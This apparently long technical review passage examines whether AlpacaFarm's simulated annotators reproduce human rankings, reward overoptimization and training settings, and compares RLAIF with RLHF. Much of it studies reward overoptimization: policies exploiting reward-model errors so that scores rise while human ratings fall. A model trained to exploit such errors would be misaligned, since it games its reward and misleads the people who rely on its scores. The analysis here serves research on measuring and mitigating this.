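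Six systems in AlpacaFarm are identical in both pipelines, so comparing their simulated and human rankings tests only the judge. The two rankings differ only in the order of SFT 52k and SFT 10k, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94, similar to that of the overall test. A study limited to these six systems would have found a reassuringly high correlation without testing simulated training labels.

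Dubois and colleagues also checked whether the choice of instructions affected the ranking. They selected 200 real questions from their online demo and used the evaluation annotator to score 11 systems on them. The preference methods among these systems were trained in simulation. The win-rates closely followed those on the 805 public instructions, with an $R^2$ of 0.97, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.90. Large differences between systems probably carried over, while some systems with similar win-rates switched order. People judged none of these answers, so the check supports the choice of instructions but adds no evidence that the simulated judge agrees with humans.

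### What later studies have tested

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), a judge-only study, improves on part of AlpacaFarm's analysis. It uses repeated resampling to estimate 95% confidence intervals for the correlation between automatic and human rankings. AlpacaFarm gives standard errors for its win-rates but no interval for its correlation. That interval would have been wide, because AlpacaFarm had only six trained systems and two of them were 0.1 points apart.

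*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of user votes as its human standard, in a version corrected for style to reduce possible biases. That version makes sense for measuring the quality of finished models, but it would be the wrong target for a simulator, which has to reproduce crowdworkers' preference for length and lists.

A limited search of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no study that repeated AlpacaFarm's full two-pipeline design. Other work may exist, but the evidence that simulated pipelines rank training methods correctly still seems to come mainly from this one 2023 experiment.

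The closest recent study is Galatolo and Beloucif's *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). They trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using 500 labeled pairs, and had it label up to 50,000 more. They then trained models with DPO and three related methods (IPO, CPO and KTO), once on the classifier's labels and once on the original ones. A language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged the results in both cases, so the study varies the training labels but not the judge.

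The effect of changing the labels depended heavily on the training method. On HH-RLHF, Galatolo and Beloucif compared Qwen 3 14B trained on the classifier's labels with the same model trained on the original labels. The version trained on the classifier's labels won about 32% of comparisons and lost 66% when both were trained with DPO, but won about 85% and lost 14% with IPO. A difference this large could change the order of the two methods in a ranking. The pattern was weaker for some other models, and a classifier trained on activations makes different errors from a prompted annotator.

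Four people judged 250 pairs of answers from three of the model and method combinations. In both their verdicts and the language model's, IPO did better with the classifier's labels and DPO did better with the original ones. This is a useful check on the judge, but it covers too few combinations to give a human ranking of all four methods.

Training settings also affected how much imperfect labels hurt a method. Galatolo and Beloucif tried label smoothing with DPO on their smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B. When they raised the smoothing from 0 to 0.4, the model lost 33% of comparisons with the version trained on original labels, down from 63%. Wins rose from 17% to 25%, and the remaining drop in losses became ties. Researchers who test DPO on simulated labels without smoothing could therefore rank it too low, even if the same settings work well with human labels.

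## Checking whether the simulator reproduces overoptimization

A researcher who trains on human labels has to decide when to stop, because beyond some point the reward score keeps rising while people like the answers less. Ranking methods does not test whether the simulator reproduces this effect, since each method appears at only one setting. Dubois and colleagues therefore ran three methods at several strengths of optimization and plotted each model's win-rate against its average reward score.

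### Three sources of labels

The experiment compared PPO, best-of-*n* and expert iteration in three pipelines. In the first, people supplied the labels and judged the results. In the second, the noisy pool supplied the labels and the evaluation annotator judged the results. In the third, the single-prompt GPT-4 annotator did both. Optimization gets stronger with more training steps in PPO and with a larger *n* in the other two methods.

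| | Human labels | Noisy pool | Single-prompt GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising |
| Best-of-*n* | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising |
| Expert iteration | Levels off | Levels off | Keeps rising |
| Largest *n* for best-of-*n* | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| PPO or best-of-*n* ahead | PPO | PPO | Best-of-1024, by a wide margin |

Expert iteration may level off because it imitates the best-of-*n* answers imperfectly and never pushes the reward score high enough to do damage.

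Relying on the GPT-4 pipeline would lead a researcher to poor decisions. The best *n* was around 16, so choosing 1,024 would mean generating 64 times as many answers per request and getting worse ones. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps, both with human labels and with the noisy pool, but the GPT-4 results would give a researcher reason to keep training. They also rank best-of-*n* above PPO, contrary to the human result.

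That reversed order may partly reflect how far each method was from its peak. If win-rates never fall, the method that uses more computation tends to win. Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels and found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-*n*. PPO's lead therefore doesn't depend on noisy labels, and it might have appeared in the GPT-4 pipeline too if both methods had reached their peaks.

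The GPT-4 pipeline also uses a different judge, GPT-4 itself. If GPT-4 overrates some kind of answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to overrate it too, and GPT-4 will then give the resulting answers high scores. Human ratings could therefore fall while GPT-4's ratings rise. To test this, crowdworkers could judge the pipeline's best-of-16 and best-of-1024 answers, which would cost $484.

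### How much the human curves can show

Each human curve has only three settings from which to locate a peak: *n* = 4, 16 and 128 for best-of-*n* and expert iteration, and 40, 80 and 200 steps for PPO. If the true win-rate were the same at all three, the last measured win-rate would still be lower than the best of the other two two-thirds of the time by chance. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so a fall needs to be about five points to stand out clearly.

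To judge how large a fall to expect, it helps to measure how far best-of-*n* moves the model from its starting point. Let $u$ be the share of the SFT model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Before selection, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Picking the best of *n* answers gives it the density $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

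The formula gives a value in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is exact when no two answers tie. The value grows slowly, from 1.8 nats at *n* = 16 to 5.9 at *n* = 1,024, because each doubling of *n* eventually adds only about 0.7 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the true quality of best-of-*n* answers follows a simple curve. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and quality measured from the starting model,

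$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization cuts into it. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose this form from experiments up to about *n* = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to 60,000. If AlpacaFarm's human curve had the same form with a peak at *n* = 16, it would look like this:

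| *n* | KL (nats) | Gain over the starting model, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 128 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 36% |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | −31% |

With human labels, best-of-16 gained about 6.4 points over SFT 10k. If win-rate is proportional to quality, the curve predicts a fall of only 1.3 points by *n* = 128, which is too small to detect reliably with 805 instructions. A clearly visible fall would mean that quality dropped faster than the curve predicts or that chance exaggerated the drop. Human evaluation at *n* = 1,024 would have been more informative, because the predicted fall there is about four points, and it would have cost $242.

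Dubois and colleagues list a human win-rate of 50.7% for best-of-1024, but this is almost certainly the best-of-16 result under the wrong label, because the human runs stopped at *n* = 128. The figure therefore does not contradict a fall in human win-rate after *n* = 16.

The tested settings are also too coarse to show that the peaks match exactly. If 16 was the best of the three values tested, the true peak could be anywhere between 4 and 128. For PPO, the researchers tested nothing before step 40 with human labels and nothing between steps 80 and 200.

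### Label flips as the cause

Dubois and colleagues suggest that human variability contributes to overoptimization by making the reward model worse. In slides from a 2023 talk on the paper, they state more simply that noisy human feedback leads to overoptimization.

To find out which part of the simulator mattered, they trained a reward model on each combination of its two sources of variability, the mix of annotators and the label flips. This test used only best-of-*n*.

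| | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 13-annotator pool | Win-rate keeps rising | Strongest overoptimization |
| Single-prompt GPT-4 | Win-rate keeps rising | Overoptimization seems present |

The flips accounted for most of the difference. Mixing models and prompts did not produce a fall on its own, but it seems to have made the fall larger when combined with the flips.

The researchers also varied the flip rate. They found no overoptimization at 0% or 17.5%, some at 25%, and more at 35%. This is good evidence that flips can cause overoptimization in this setup, because they changed the rate deliberately and overoptimization increased at the higher rates.

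How random flips do this is less obvious, since they favor neither answer. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where both are normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

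If the noise varies as much as quality does, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers still never lowers quality on average, so this kind of noise explains disappointing gains but not a decline.

Quality falls only if the noise has a different distribution or the errors grow as the answers change. Gao and colleagues think growing errors are the main cause, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the training data, and the features the reward model favors no longer indicate quality in those answers. Their example is a reward model that keeps favoring longer answers after the extra words stop helping.

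Label flips could make this more likely by hiding subtler signs of quality. Wu's DeBERTa reward models relied more on length as the labels became noisier, which fits this explanation. If it is right, random label errors lead to a consistent error in the reward model, which optimization then exploits.

### A noise rate chosen for its result

Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% noise rate because it was the smallest rate they tested that produced overoptimization, not because it was an independent estimate of human noise. The noisy pool's overoptimization is therefore partly built in, and counting it as a successful prediction of human behavior would be circular.

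They defend the flip rate by noting that it also brings the simulator's variance to 0.43, much closer to the human 0.35 than single-prompt GPT-4's variance is. But the pool without flips has a variance of 0.26, which is nearly as close, and training on its labels did not produce overoptimization.

The 17.5% test is a bigger problem for this defense. At that flip rate, the calculation that reproduces the noisy pool's variance of 0.43 gives about 0.39, assuming that the researchers flipped the pool's labels and that all pairs are equally hard. If the pool is instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the variance is about 0.37. Either way, the pool's labels already varied more than people's, but its win-rate did not fall.

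A builder who matched the simulator's noise to human variance, by flipping about one label in nine, would probably have seen no overoptimization and wrongly predicted that there would be none with human labels.

Variance also doesn't explain why some simulated conditions overoptimize and others don't. GPT-4 with 25% flips should have a variance of about 0.36 to 0.38, almost the same as the pool with 17.5% flips, but only the GPT-4 condition seemed to overoptimize. Unless the difference between these runs was due to chance, something besides the overall amount of disagreement must matter.

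Some of the evidence is less circular. The flip-rate test used best-of-*n*, so it did not guarantee that PPO's performance would also rise and fall or that expert iteration's would level off. The researchers also chose the rate because it produced a fall, not because it put the peak near *n* = 16 or PPO above best-of-*n*. All of these features matched the human results.

However, the match in PPO's peak is weaker than it looks. The researchers tuned PPO separately for the two kinds of labels and used a KL coefficient ten times larger with human labels, so forty training steps don't represent the same amount of optimization in the two pipelines. The order of the methods is also weak evidence for the noise, since Gao and colleagues found a similar order without noise.

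Answer lengths provide another check, and the result depends on the method:

| Average length in characters | Human labels | Noisy pool |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | Not reported | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | Not reported |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | Not reported |

For best-of-*n*, the two reward models chose answers of almost the same length at every setting. The simulator seems to have reproduced how strongly human labelers favor longer answers, at least among answers the SFT model already writes.

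With PPO, answers became longer between steps 20 and 80 in simulation, but shorter between steps 40 and 200 with human labels. The larger KL coefficient may explain some of this difference, because it pulls the model back toward the SFT model's short answers. A researcher who used the simulator to study *how* PPO overoptimizes would conclude that answers become too long, which is not what happened with human labels.

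### Overoptimization without label noise

Label noise is not necessary for overoptimization in general. Gao and colleagues labeled each pair with a gold reward model that always preferred the higher-scoring answer, so the labels were perfectly consistent, and quality still rose and then fell. They also tried drawing labels at random according to the scores, but kept the consistent ones because random labels gave noisier results.

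Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar design with and without noise. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's own reward model, which Dubois and colleagues had trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The three studies differ in most of the ways that might matter:

| | Dubois and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues |
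|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People, the pool or GPT-4 | Gold reward model, 6 billion parameters | Gold reward model, 7 billion parameters |
| Flipped labels | None in human data; 0% to 35% in simulation | None | 0%, 25% or 35% |
| Size of trained reward model | 7 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion |
| Training comparisons | 10,000 | Up to 90,000 | Up to 46,000 |
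| Largest *n* | 128 with people, 1,024 in simulation | 60,000 | 12,500 |
| Largest KL (nats) | 3.9 with people, 5.9 in simulation | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels in one of their comparisons with Gao and colleagues because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see, even at *n* = 12,500. This suggests that label noise makes the decline start earlier or go deeper. AlpacaFarm's runs without flips stopped at 5.9 nats, so a decline could still occur beyond that point. The finding of no overoptimization in the GPT-4 pipeline therefore applies only up to *n* = 1,024.

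The noise Coste and colleagues added is also closer to human variability than AlpacaFarm's. They flipped labels that would otherwise have been perfectly consistent, which gives a variance of about 0.33, while AlpacaFarm flipped labels that already varied and ended up at 0.43. Single reward models still overoptimized under the lower noise, so a human level of random error can be enough to cause overoptimization, given smaller reward models and a longer range. This supports the explanation Dubois and colleagues proposed, although their own 17.5% test does not.

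Coste and colleagues also trained five copies of the 44-million-parameter reward model on the same clean labels, changing only the random seed. Only some of the copies were overoptimized, and loss on held-out comparisons did not predict which ones. The copy with the highest loss was not overoptimized, but some with lower losses were. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss resist optimization equally well, but loss may predict this resistance only when the differences in loss are larger than those between seeds.

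This matters for AlpacaFarm's flip-rate test, where each curve comes from one reward model. With another seed, the pool might have overoptimized at a 17.5% flip rate, or GPT-4 might have overoptimized without any flips. Coste and colleagues used far smaller reward models, whose results may depend more on the seed. Still, only repeating the training with different seeds can show how stable AlpacaFarm's results are.

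### What else could produce the fall

Random noise could explain the decline seen with human labels, but so could too little data, a reward model too small to represent human preferences, or systematic errors in the labels. Several of these causes may act together.

There is good evidence that scarce data contributes to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons led to better answers and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels are equivalent to at most about 2,500 clean ones, which is close to the 2,000-comparison threshold, although the threshold may differ for AlpacaFarm's larger reward model.

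A recent experiment also suggests that more data can make up for noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced consistent labels with random draws from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Everything else stayed the same, including the initial model and the order of comparisons. The scaling trend persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that more samples may be needed for the noise to average out, and AlpacaFarm had only 10,000 labels.

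Limited capacity mattered in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where $\beta$, the coefficient behind the fall, shrank steadily as the reward model grew. It is a less likely explanation for the fall in AlpacaFarm, whose reward model is more than twice the size of their largest. All three AlpacaFarm pipelines also used reward models of the same size and the same number of labels, so neither factor can explain by itself why human labels led to a fall and GPT-4 labels did not. But human preferences may be harder to learn, in which case a reward model large enough for GPT-4's preferences could be too small for people's.

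Systematic human error is the hardest explanation to test. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models memorize the resulting errors, which optimization then exploits. To make the win-rate fall, these errors must affect the labels more than the final judgments, because a preference shared by labelers and judges would raise the reward score and the win-rate together. For example, raters who skim might favor the longer of two short answers but notice the padding once every answer is long.

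Consistent errors are not always more harmful than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, systematically shifting the training ratings barely changed the reward models' accuracy, while random labels reduced it. But benchmark accuracy is weak evidence of what happens under optimization.

Coste and colleagues' main experiment helps distinguish memorized errors from scarce information. They scored each answer with five reward models trained on identical labels, then either used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n*, with and without flipped labels. If all five models had memorized the same wrong labels, they would have overrated the same answers and both methods would have failed.

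The five reward models also disagreed much more when trained on flipped labels. The noise seems to have left them with too little reliable information to agree on unfamiliar answers, much as a small dataset would. This favors scarce information over memorization as the explanation, but only for random flips, because Coste and colleagues' labels contained no systematic human errors for the models to learn.

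### An experiment to separate the explanations

The matched-size control, which compares 2,500 clean pool labels with 10,000 noisy ones, can also show whether the fall comes from noise or from too little data. A third set of 40,000 noisy labels, equivalent to about 10,000 clean ones, would show whether more data removes the fall.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
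|---|---|---|
| Random noise, apart from lost information | Train on 2,500 clean pool labels | The fall disappears or comes much later |
| Too little data | Train on 2,500 clean labels, then on 40,000 noisy ones | The small clean set produces a fall; the large noisy set does not, at least up to *n* = 1,024 |
| Limited capacity | Train a larger reward model on the same labels | The fall comes later |
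| Systematic human error | Replace each human label with the majority of five | The fall remains about as early |

Labeling and judging for the simulated part would be inexpensive. The labels would cost about $330: $60 for 10,000 noisy labels, $30 for 2,500 clean ones and $240 for 40,000 noisy ones. Training five reward models on each set and judging each at five values of *n* would add about $725. Alpaca has just enough instructions for the largest set after setting aside those used for supervised fine-tuning and validation.

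Computation limits how large *n* can be. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, even with a model of only 1.4 billion parameters. However, all the reward models can score the same answers, and one large sample provides estimates for every smaller *n*. An *n* of 1,024 is enough to compare the label sets, but finding out whether clean labels eventually cause a fall would require a larger *n*.

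The human part would cost more, about $12,000 for four additional labels on each of the 10,000 pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, a majority of five would reduce the share of labels that contradict the usual preference from 25% to 10%. If the fall then moved to a larger *n*, random disagreement was probably an important cause. If it did not move, systematic error would become more likely, but limited reward model capacity could not be ruled out without also trying a larger model.

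Combining several reward models would be a cheaper first test with people. A researcher could train five on the existing human labels, select the answers whose lowest score is highest, and have crowdworkers judge the results at *n* = 16 and *n* = 1,024 for $484. Repeating the test with a single reward model would cost another $484 and provide the comparison that AlpacaFarm's human curves lack. If only the single model's answers got worse, the decline would come mainly from errors that differ between reward models. If both got worse, the five models would share the error, as would happen if it came from the labels they were all trained on.

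## Moving settings and trained models from simulation to people

After an experiment in simulation, a researcher could carry over the training method, the settings that worked best, or the trained model itself. AlpacaFarm's ranking test supports carrying over only the method, because Dubois and colleagues retrained the models on human labels before people judged them. The researchers also had people judge models trained in simulation, and those results were less encouraging.

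### How people rated models trained in simulation

This transfer test used the best PPO model trained on the noisy pool's labels and a PPO model trained on single-prompt GPT-4 labels. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers with Davinci003's, as in the main human evaluation.

| Model | Source of training labels | Human win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | People | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | People | 51% |
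| PPO, 30 steps | Single-prompt GPT-4 | 50% |
| SFT 10k (starting model) | None | 44% |
| PPO, 40 steps | Noisy pool | 43% |

If the workers judged all 805 instructions, each win-rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Training on the noisy pool's labels therefore produced no improvement that people could detect. Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win-rate by about six points, which matched best-of-16 with human labels but was five points below PPO with human labels.

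The simulated judge gave a very different picture of the model trained on the noisy pool. In this table, the estimate of 46% comes from the public leaderboard's score for PPO trained on human labels, converted to the pool's scale:

| Model | Win-rate judged by the pool | Win-rate judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO trained on human labels | About 46% (rough estimate) | 55.1% |

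The pool of simulated annotators rates both PPO models about ten points above the starting model. People see a gain of 11 points in the model trained on human labels and no gain in the model trained on the pool's labels. The pool overstates the second model's gain by about 11 points, more than three standard errors.

A likely reason is that the pool's errors affect both training and evaluation. The reward model learns them from the labels, PPO produces answers that exploit them, and the pool makes the same errors when it judges those answers. Similar gains from PPO in the two pipelines therefore do not mean that the two models improved in the same way. A simulated win-rate can be useful evidence about a method but a poor predictor of how people will rate the specific model tested.

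### Whether a faithful simulator must train worse models

Dubois and colleagues see a trade-off between faithfulness and performance in the transfer test results. The noisy pool reproduces the overoptimization seen with human labels, but training on its labels produces a worse model than training on GPT-4's consistent labels. They recommend the noisy pool for choosing methods and a single consistent annotator for training models that people will use directly.

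The seven-point difference between the two models is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of instructions. But the researchers did only one PPO run for each kind of label, and a different random seed might give a different gap. One run also stopped at 40 steps and the other at 30. The researchers call the models matched but do not explain, in their account of the test, what they matched.

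The two label sources differ in more than faithfulness. The pool includes weaker judges than GPT-4, and its label flips alone make 10,000 labels equivalent to at most 2,500 clean ones, so we would expect a worse model even if faithfulness itself did no harm. Training PPO on the pool's labels without flips would separate the effect of the flips from that of the pool's own judgments, and would cost about $362, including the human evaluation. A win-rate near 50% would suggest that the flips caused the worse result, and one near 43% would suggest that the pool's judgments did.

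The trade-off does not hold for human labels, which are noisy and led to overoptimization but still trained the best model in the table. A simulator that matched the share of people preferring each answer, on every pair, would produce statistically equivalent data, so its PPO model should also win about 55% of comparisons. The noisy pool's model won 43%, which suggests that the pool still differs from people in what it rewards. The trade-off seems specific to imitating people by adding random errors to annotators that already make systematic ones.

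Part of the 12-point gap may come from how the researchers chose when to stop training each model. People judged the PPO model trained on human labels at three points in training, so the researchers could report the best one. If they chose step 40 for the model trained on simulated labels because of its simulated win-rate, people might have preferred an earlier version. Collecting human judgments of that model at steps 10 and 20 would test this and cost $484.

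The evaluation may also have favored PPO with human labels, since the same small group of crowdworkers apparently provided its training labels and judged its outputs. Their shared tastes would help that model more than the ones trained on simulated labels. A different group of raters might find a smaller gap, or even prefer the model trained on GPT-4's labels.

Even a developer who wants to directly release a model trained with the GPT-4 annotator still needs people to decide when training should end. Win-rates kept rising when GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so this simulation gives no reason to stop at step 30 of 390.

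### Why the KL coefficients differed tenfold

Settings also failed to carry over directly. For PPO, Dubois and colleagues chose a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 in simulation. The scale of the reward scores and the stopping point can both contribute to such a gap.

The effect of scale follows from PPO's objective, in which $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If training continued until it reached the maximum of this objective, the model would be

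$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the ratio of the score to $\beta$ matters here, so a reward model with smaller score gaps needs a smaller $\beta$. But label noise should make the noisy pool's gaps only about half as large as those from human labels, which leaves most of the tenfold difference unexplained.

The stopping rule can explain much of the rest, because a run that stops early never gets near $p^*$. In a simplified model of training, let $s$ be how strongly the model favors high-scoring answers, so that its probabilities are proportional to $p_{\text{SFT}}\exp(s\hat R_\phi)$. The value of $s$ starts at zero and has its optimum at $1/\beta$. If each step raises $s$ by $\eta(1-\beta s)$, which shrinks as the penalty catches up with the reward, then after $t$ steps

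$$s(t) \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\beta\eta t}}{\beta}$$

Early in training this is close to $\eta t$, which does not depend on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the limit is $s = 50$. Reaching $s = 5$ takes only about 5% fewer steps with $\beta = 0.002$. If both runs continued to their limits, the one with the smaller $\beta$ would favor high scores ten times as strongly.

Because PPO's win-rate peaked early in training, the models people liked best probably came from the phase when the coefficient has little effect. If so, several coefficients would have worked about equally well, and with only a few tuning runs, 0.02 could have come out best for one kind of label and 0.002 for the other partly by chance. The coefficient would matter much more in longer training runs.

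A correct ranking of methods does not solve this problem. In the ranking test, PPO had a different coefficient in each pipeline, so the matching order shows that PPO does well when a researcher tunes it for each kind of label, but not how it would do on human labels with the settings chosen in simulation. PPO's human win-rate was only 4.4 points above best-of-*n*'s, and a badly chosen coefficient or stopping point could remove that lead.

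### Retuning a method on human labels

AlpacaFarm's experience with the KL coefficient suggests the following procedure:

1. Tune all candidate methods in simulation and choose one by its simulated win-rate.
2. Carry over a wide range of settings. A range reaching ten times above and below the simulated KL coefficient would only just have included the value that Dubois and colleagues chose for human labels.
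3. Collect human labels, train a new reward model on them, and run the method at several coefficients, saving the model at several points along the way.
4. Have people judge the saved models on validation instructions, then confirm the best ones on instructions that played no part in the choice.

Step 2 is easier if the researcher first divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the starting model's answers. A given coefficient then has roughly the same effect with simulated and human labels. KL divergence is a better guide to when to stop than the number of training steps, because it does not depend on the learning rate or batch size. Neither adjustment can predict where training on human labels will peak, because the peak also depends on errors in those labels that the simulation may not reproduce.

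At AlpacaFarm's rates, the final step costs less than the $3,000 for the training labels. Three coefficients and three stopping points give nine models, and judging each on 300 instructions would cost about $810. Each win-rate would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so if all nine models were equally good, the apparent winner would look about four points better than it is. It is therefore important to confirm the result by judging the best two on all 805 test instructions, which would add $484.

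### Training matched models on human and AI labels

A developer may skip human labels and release a model trained on AI labels. Whether this works is a separate question from whether a simulator is faithful. Researchers have tested it directly by training one copy of a model on human labels and another on AI labels, then asking people which they prefer.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a language model in place of the human labelers. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2. The summarization data had 92,000 comparisons, and each dialogue dataset had more than 40,000.

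The researchers designed the AI labeler to be consistent. For summaries, it wrote its reasoning and then gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave when shown the answers in both orders. Its labels therefore resemble those of AlpacaFarm's single-prompt GPT-4 annotator more than those of the noisy pool. Three people judged each set of outputs from the finished models.

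| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
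| Reward model accuracy on human labels, helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. Reward models trained on AI labels were two to eight points less accurate at predicting human labels, but the resulting language models were at least as good.

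The harmlessness result shows that AI labels can be good training data without faithfully simulating human labels. The model trained on AI labels reached a harmless rate of 88%, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. A researcher using the AI labels to predict the result of training on human labels would therefore have overestimated the harmless rate by 12 percentage points.

The study leaves most of the fidelity question open. It used only one reinforcement learning method, so it cannot show whether AI labels would rank several methods correctly. People judged only the selected version of each model, so the study provides no human evidence about overoptimization. The researchers report a single KL coefficient, 0.05, for both kinds of labels, but results from AlpacaFarm suggest that each kind may need its own tuning. They chose when to stop training using a language model's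 verdicts and their own reading of about a dozen examples, which could have favored the model trained on AI labels.

The two studies also differ in their findings on the quality of AI labels. In AlpacaFarm, PPO with GPT-4's labels trailed PPO with human labels by five points. The choice of raters may explain some of this difference. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from older OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, so the people who judged the finished models were probably not the ones whose labels had trained them. That would remove the advantage that AlpacaFarm's human-label model seems to have gained from an overlap in raters.

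### What makes AI labels good enough

AI labels might work mainly because the labeler is much more capable than the model in training. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports work suggesting that many of the observed gains come from this gap in capability. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 was far more capable than LLaMA 7B, so its transfer test cannot rule out this explanation.

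Lee and colleagues trained a summarization model using preference labels from a labeler of the same size. This labeler agreed with human labels only 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the largest PaLM 2. But people still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the larger labeler was used, and the difference was not statistically significant. A large improvement on this task therefore doesn't require a stronger labeler. However, the small labeler had general instruction training that the summarization model lacked, so its labels may still have provided information the model didn't already have.

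The GRAPE paper also describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. If that is right, the better source depends on the amount of data. Suppose people are evenly split over a feature of an answer, and an AI labeler always misestimates their preference by five percentage points. An estimate from 100 human labels has a standard error of five points, so the two sources are about equally accurate. With 10,000 human labels, the standard error falls to half a point, while the AI labeler's error stays at five.

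Dataset size does not explain the results so far. If more data favored human labels, we would expect them to do better in the larger experiment. Instead, they beat simulated labels with AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons and only tied with them in the summarization experiment, which used 92,000. Differences in tasks, raters and tuning may have mattered more. Human raters also share biases, such as a preference for length, that more data would not remove.

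The opposite results for IPO and DPO in Galatolo and Beloucif's experiment suggest that the training method matters too. They also trained a version on random labels, and people clearly preferred DPO with the classifier's labels to that version. The classifier's labels therefore contained information that DPO used less well than IPO did. A tie between human and AI labels under one training method may not hold under another.

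How people label can matter as much as whether they label at all. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared ways of checking preference data before training a reward model on it. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar examples that people had already labeled recovered 0.9 points.

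In a separate experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised reward model benchmark scores by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidance for each comparison, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had a general guideline but none of this support, so their labels are probably most like those that produced the 0.4-point gain. The experiment's benchmark scores are not human judgments of trained language models, and high scores do not guarantee good training results.

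Combining AI and human labels might keep costs low while preserving the accuracy of human labels. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries by training one reward model on both sets. The resulting model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, not a significant difference. But pooling the labels treats them as equally reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes work by Xia and colleagues that combines a small human set with a large, biased AI set and proves conditions for recovering human preferences. Such a method could correct an AI labeler's errors before training, but the human set would have to cover the comparisons the labeler gets wrong.

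## Reusing a simulator with new models, tasks and raters

Researchers who reuse a simulator usually change the model they train, the instructions, the raters they want to imitate, or the language models that imitate those raters. AlpacaFarm's validation covers only one combination of these. After a change, a researcher has to decide which results still hold and which to test again.

### What AlpacaFarm's validation covers

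Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned only models based on LLaMA 7B, used fairly simple single-turn instructions, and collected human labels from one small group of crowdworkers. They do not expect these limits to make their simulator, AlpacaFarm, much less useful, but they did not test this. They advise users to be vigilant and hope to validate the simulator further as more datasets and base models become available.

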